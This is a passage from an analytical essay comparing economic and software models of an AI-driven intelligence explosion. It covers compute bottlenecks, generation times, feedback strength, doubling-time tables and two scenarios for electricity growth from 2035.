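With median settings, better research taste alone doesn't produce an explosion, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. The model also lets compute grow, which can sustain a takeoff that would otherwise slow down.

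Using the model, forecaster Eli Lifland gets a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. His own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure so much mainly because the model leaves out AI automating chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

That adjustment gives the slower loops a large role, perhaps too large for a three-year window. If Binder's transition times are about right, electricity output wouldn't double in that time. Better chip designs and chip factories already under construction could arrive soon enough to help, but robots building more factories would mostly come later. The AI Futures Project says that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

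### Whether the loop can run on a fixed stock of chips

The software loop could stall if AI researchers had too few chips for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu test this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers can probably replace each other.

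In their first version, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages raises compute per employee by about 2.6%. An elasticity that high suggests that clever researchers could make up for scarce chips, for example by designing small experiments more carefully. A software explosion would then be possible if returns to research were high enough.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments that are nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Since those models kept growing, cheaper compute didn't buy many more such experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.1. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace large experiments at all. Better algorithms wouldn't help, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same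 factor. Software progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their second result relies on the doubtful assumption that research always used a third as much compute as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may define research differently, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade. They don't settle the dispute, but they identify what to measure, which is how large an experiment has to be before its result applies to the biggest models.

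Better research taste is one way around the bottleneck. A company that can run only 100 large experiments will learn more if it chooses them well, which is why the AI Futures Project emphasizes taste so heavily.

Compute could also limit the value of algorithmic discoveries. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and the level of algorithms. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithms from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

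AI might also speed up only some parts of the research, which would produce a temporary spurt of progress. If a system splits its compute evenly between two processes and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total compute needed only halves.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

In the simple equations, each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, but a real company has to train and test a new model before that model can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time. He shows that capability can't become infinite on a finite date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero.

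The time each software generation takes makes a large difference even in the first year. Suppose r is 1.2 and research starts three times as fast as before. If improvements take effect immediately, software becomes about 120 times as efficient in a year and infinitely efficient after 22 months. If each generation takes three months, roughly the time Forethought gives for training a leading model, software becomes 17 times as efficient after one year and 1,200 times after two. Growth still accelerates, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

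Ord argues that economists' usual equations obscure this possibility because they allow for steady exponential growth or growth that becomes infinite, but nothing in between. He also points out that most of these models increase the number of AI workers but not their intelligence, so the models could understate what AI research would achieve.

In the physical models, the generation time includes construction lags of months to years. Software can't eliminate these lags while companies still have to pour foundations and install machines.

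### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues judge that the software loop can't yet sustain its own acceleration, because each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index adds about 9% to research productivity and 15% is needed. The 9% comes from comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with its Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI tools gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point.

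On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The company probably wouldn't have shifted that much compute unless the tools were becoming more useful.

The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms and research effort both grow 3× a year. If research effort keeps growing at that rate, the threshold changes a great deal with the speed of algorithmic progress:

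| Algorithmic progress per year | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 6× | 9% |
| 10× | 7% |

If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess, the loop would already be sustaining itself if the fourfold figure were right. At 1.5× a year, it would be far from sustaining itself. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is therefore reasonable at 3× a year, but it could be wrong if the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are correct.

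Forecasters have also been cautious. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 8%.

### All the models on comparable clocks

Every row of this table starts its clock at the model's own starting event, so the rows don't begin on the same calendar date.

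| Model | Starting event | What doubles | First doubling | Second doubling | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Speed of AI research | About 2.4 months | About 1.7 months | Yes |
| Software loop, r = 1.2, starting 3 times as fast | AI does all AI research | Software efficiency | 2.4 months | 2.1 months | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, median settings, better taste only | AI does all AI research | Speed of AI research | Varies between simulations | 1.2 times as long as the first | No, unless compute grows |
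| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots can do physical work | Robots and factories | About 1 year | 6 to 12 months | Yes |
| Binder, after the transition | The economy has the right mix of industries | All physical output | 1.2 years, or 2.2 with consumption | The same | No |
| Hanson | Machines can do any job | Total output | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | No |
| GATE | AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks | World output | About 2.3 years | No longer than the first | Until full automation |
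| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers at $15,000 each | Total output | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | Only if AI also does research |
| Binder, from today's economy | Full automation | Electricity output | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | Until it reaches its maximum |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario | Today, without full automation | Income per person | About 32 years | About 28 years | Very slowly |

(The *AI 2027* doubling times follow from its dates, if the whole series of doublings fits into about eight months. The software row assumes that improvements take effect immediately.)

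The third column matters as much as the times. A tenfold gain in software efficiency lets one data centre do work that used to need ten. On Epoch AI's index, this is worth about 15 points, close to the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. To double its electricity output, a country has to build as many power stations as it already has. Either change could happen without the other, since software efficiency could rise tenfold several times with no new power stations, and electricity output could double with no improvement in AI capabilities.

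The starting events could also be years apart. The software-driven models start with a superhuman coder, which doesn't require robots, whereas Binder's timeline starts only when robots can work in mines and steelworks. If AI automated coding in 2032 and robots could do every physical job in 2037, the software-driven timelines would start five years before Binder's.

### Two scenarios from January 2035

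This comparison assumes that AI and robots can do every job from the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE, with its median settings, puts artificial general intelligence in 2034, so the date is reasonable only for this comparison.

In the first scenario, software improves rapidly, with r at 1.2, research starting three times as fast and a new generation of AI every three months. The chips of January 2035 can then run 17 times as many AI workers by January 2036 and 1,200 times as many by January 2037. This has surprisingly little direct effect on physical growth, because machine labour at Binder's prices is already so cheap that making it free brings the first doubling of electricity forward by only 0.2 years.

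The extra AI workers matter because they can invent things. If their designs for factories, robots and power stations doubled the economy's maximum growth rate, the first doubling would take about 40% less time, according to the rough formula for seeding an automated sector, and later doublings would take half as long. Preparing the designs might take up to a year.

In the second scenario, algorithms stop improving in January 2035, and only the numbers of chips and robots compound. The number of AI workers grows with the number of chips. If that number grows 30% a year, the rate ASML plans for its EUV machines, there would be three times as many AI workers in spring 2039 as in January 2035, and ten times as many by the end of 2043. Electricity follows Binder's transition, assuming a half-year construction lag and that half of output is saved.

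| Electricity output | Software races ahead | Software stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Between August 2037 and August 2038 | Spring 2039 |
| 4× | Between late 2038 and late 2039 | Summer 2041 |
| 8× | Between late 2039 and late 2040 | End of 2043 |

AI research in the two scenarios diverges within months, but power stations look much the same in both until 2037. A government that waited for signs of an industrial boom would therefore miss most of a software explosion, but would have several years to react if software had stalled.

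The gap in the table depends on how much the new designs achieve. If AI workers invented machines that copy themselves in weeks, the timeline in the first column would be much too slow. The columns would be nearly the same if permits and construction delays cancelled most of the gain. In the second scenario, 30% growth keeps chips ahead of electricity through 2043, but they would start to fall behind if the economy later doubled every year.

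### Slow algorithms postpone the start

Both scenarios begin on the same day of full automation, but that day would probably come later if algorithms were already improving slowly before 2035, because the economy would need more chips to automate everything. The earlier calculation from GATE's equations, which starts in 2025, puts full automation in 2035 if software improves at the default speed, in 2037 at half that speed and in 2043 with no improvement. If Binder's transition followed in each case, electricity would have doubled by 2039, 2041 and 2047 respectively. Freezing algorithms from 2025 therefore delays the doubling by eight years, much longer than freezing them on the day of full automation would.

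The delay could be longer in models where more of the progress comes from software. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress toward artificial general intelligence.

The project's revisions also show how much the start of takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. With median settings, its *AI 2027* model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, whereas the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About two of those five extra years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters had earlier failed to allow properly for ideas getting harder to find. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and including the compute needed for experiments added about another. Updated estimates account for the rest.

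Kokotajlo suggests that a late start might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because the world would have so many more chips by then. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a five-year delay would leave the world with about 100 times as much computing power. But if slow algorithmic progress caused the delay, each AI worker might also need about 100 times as much compute as it would have with faster progress. The larger stock of chips would then run no more workers than the smaller stock would have five years earlier. The extra chips would make a big difference only if someone then found much better algorithms, in which case the software loop could start late and with far more hardware than *AI 2027* assumed.
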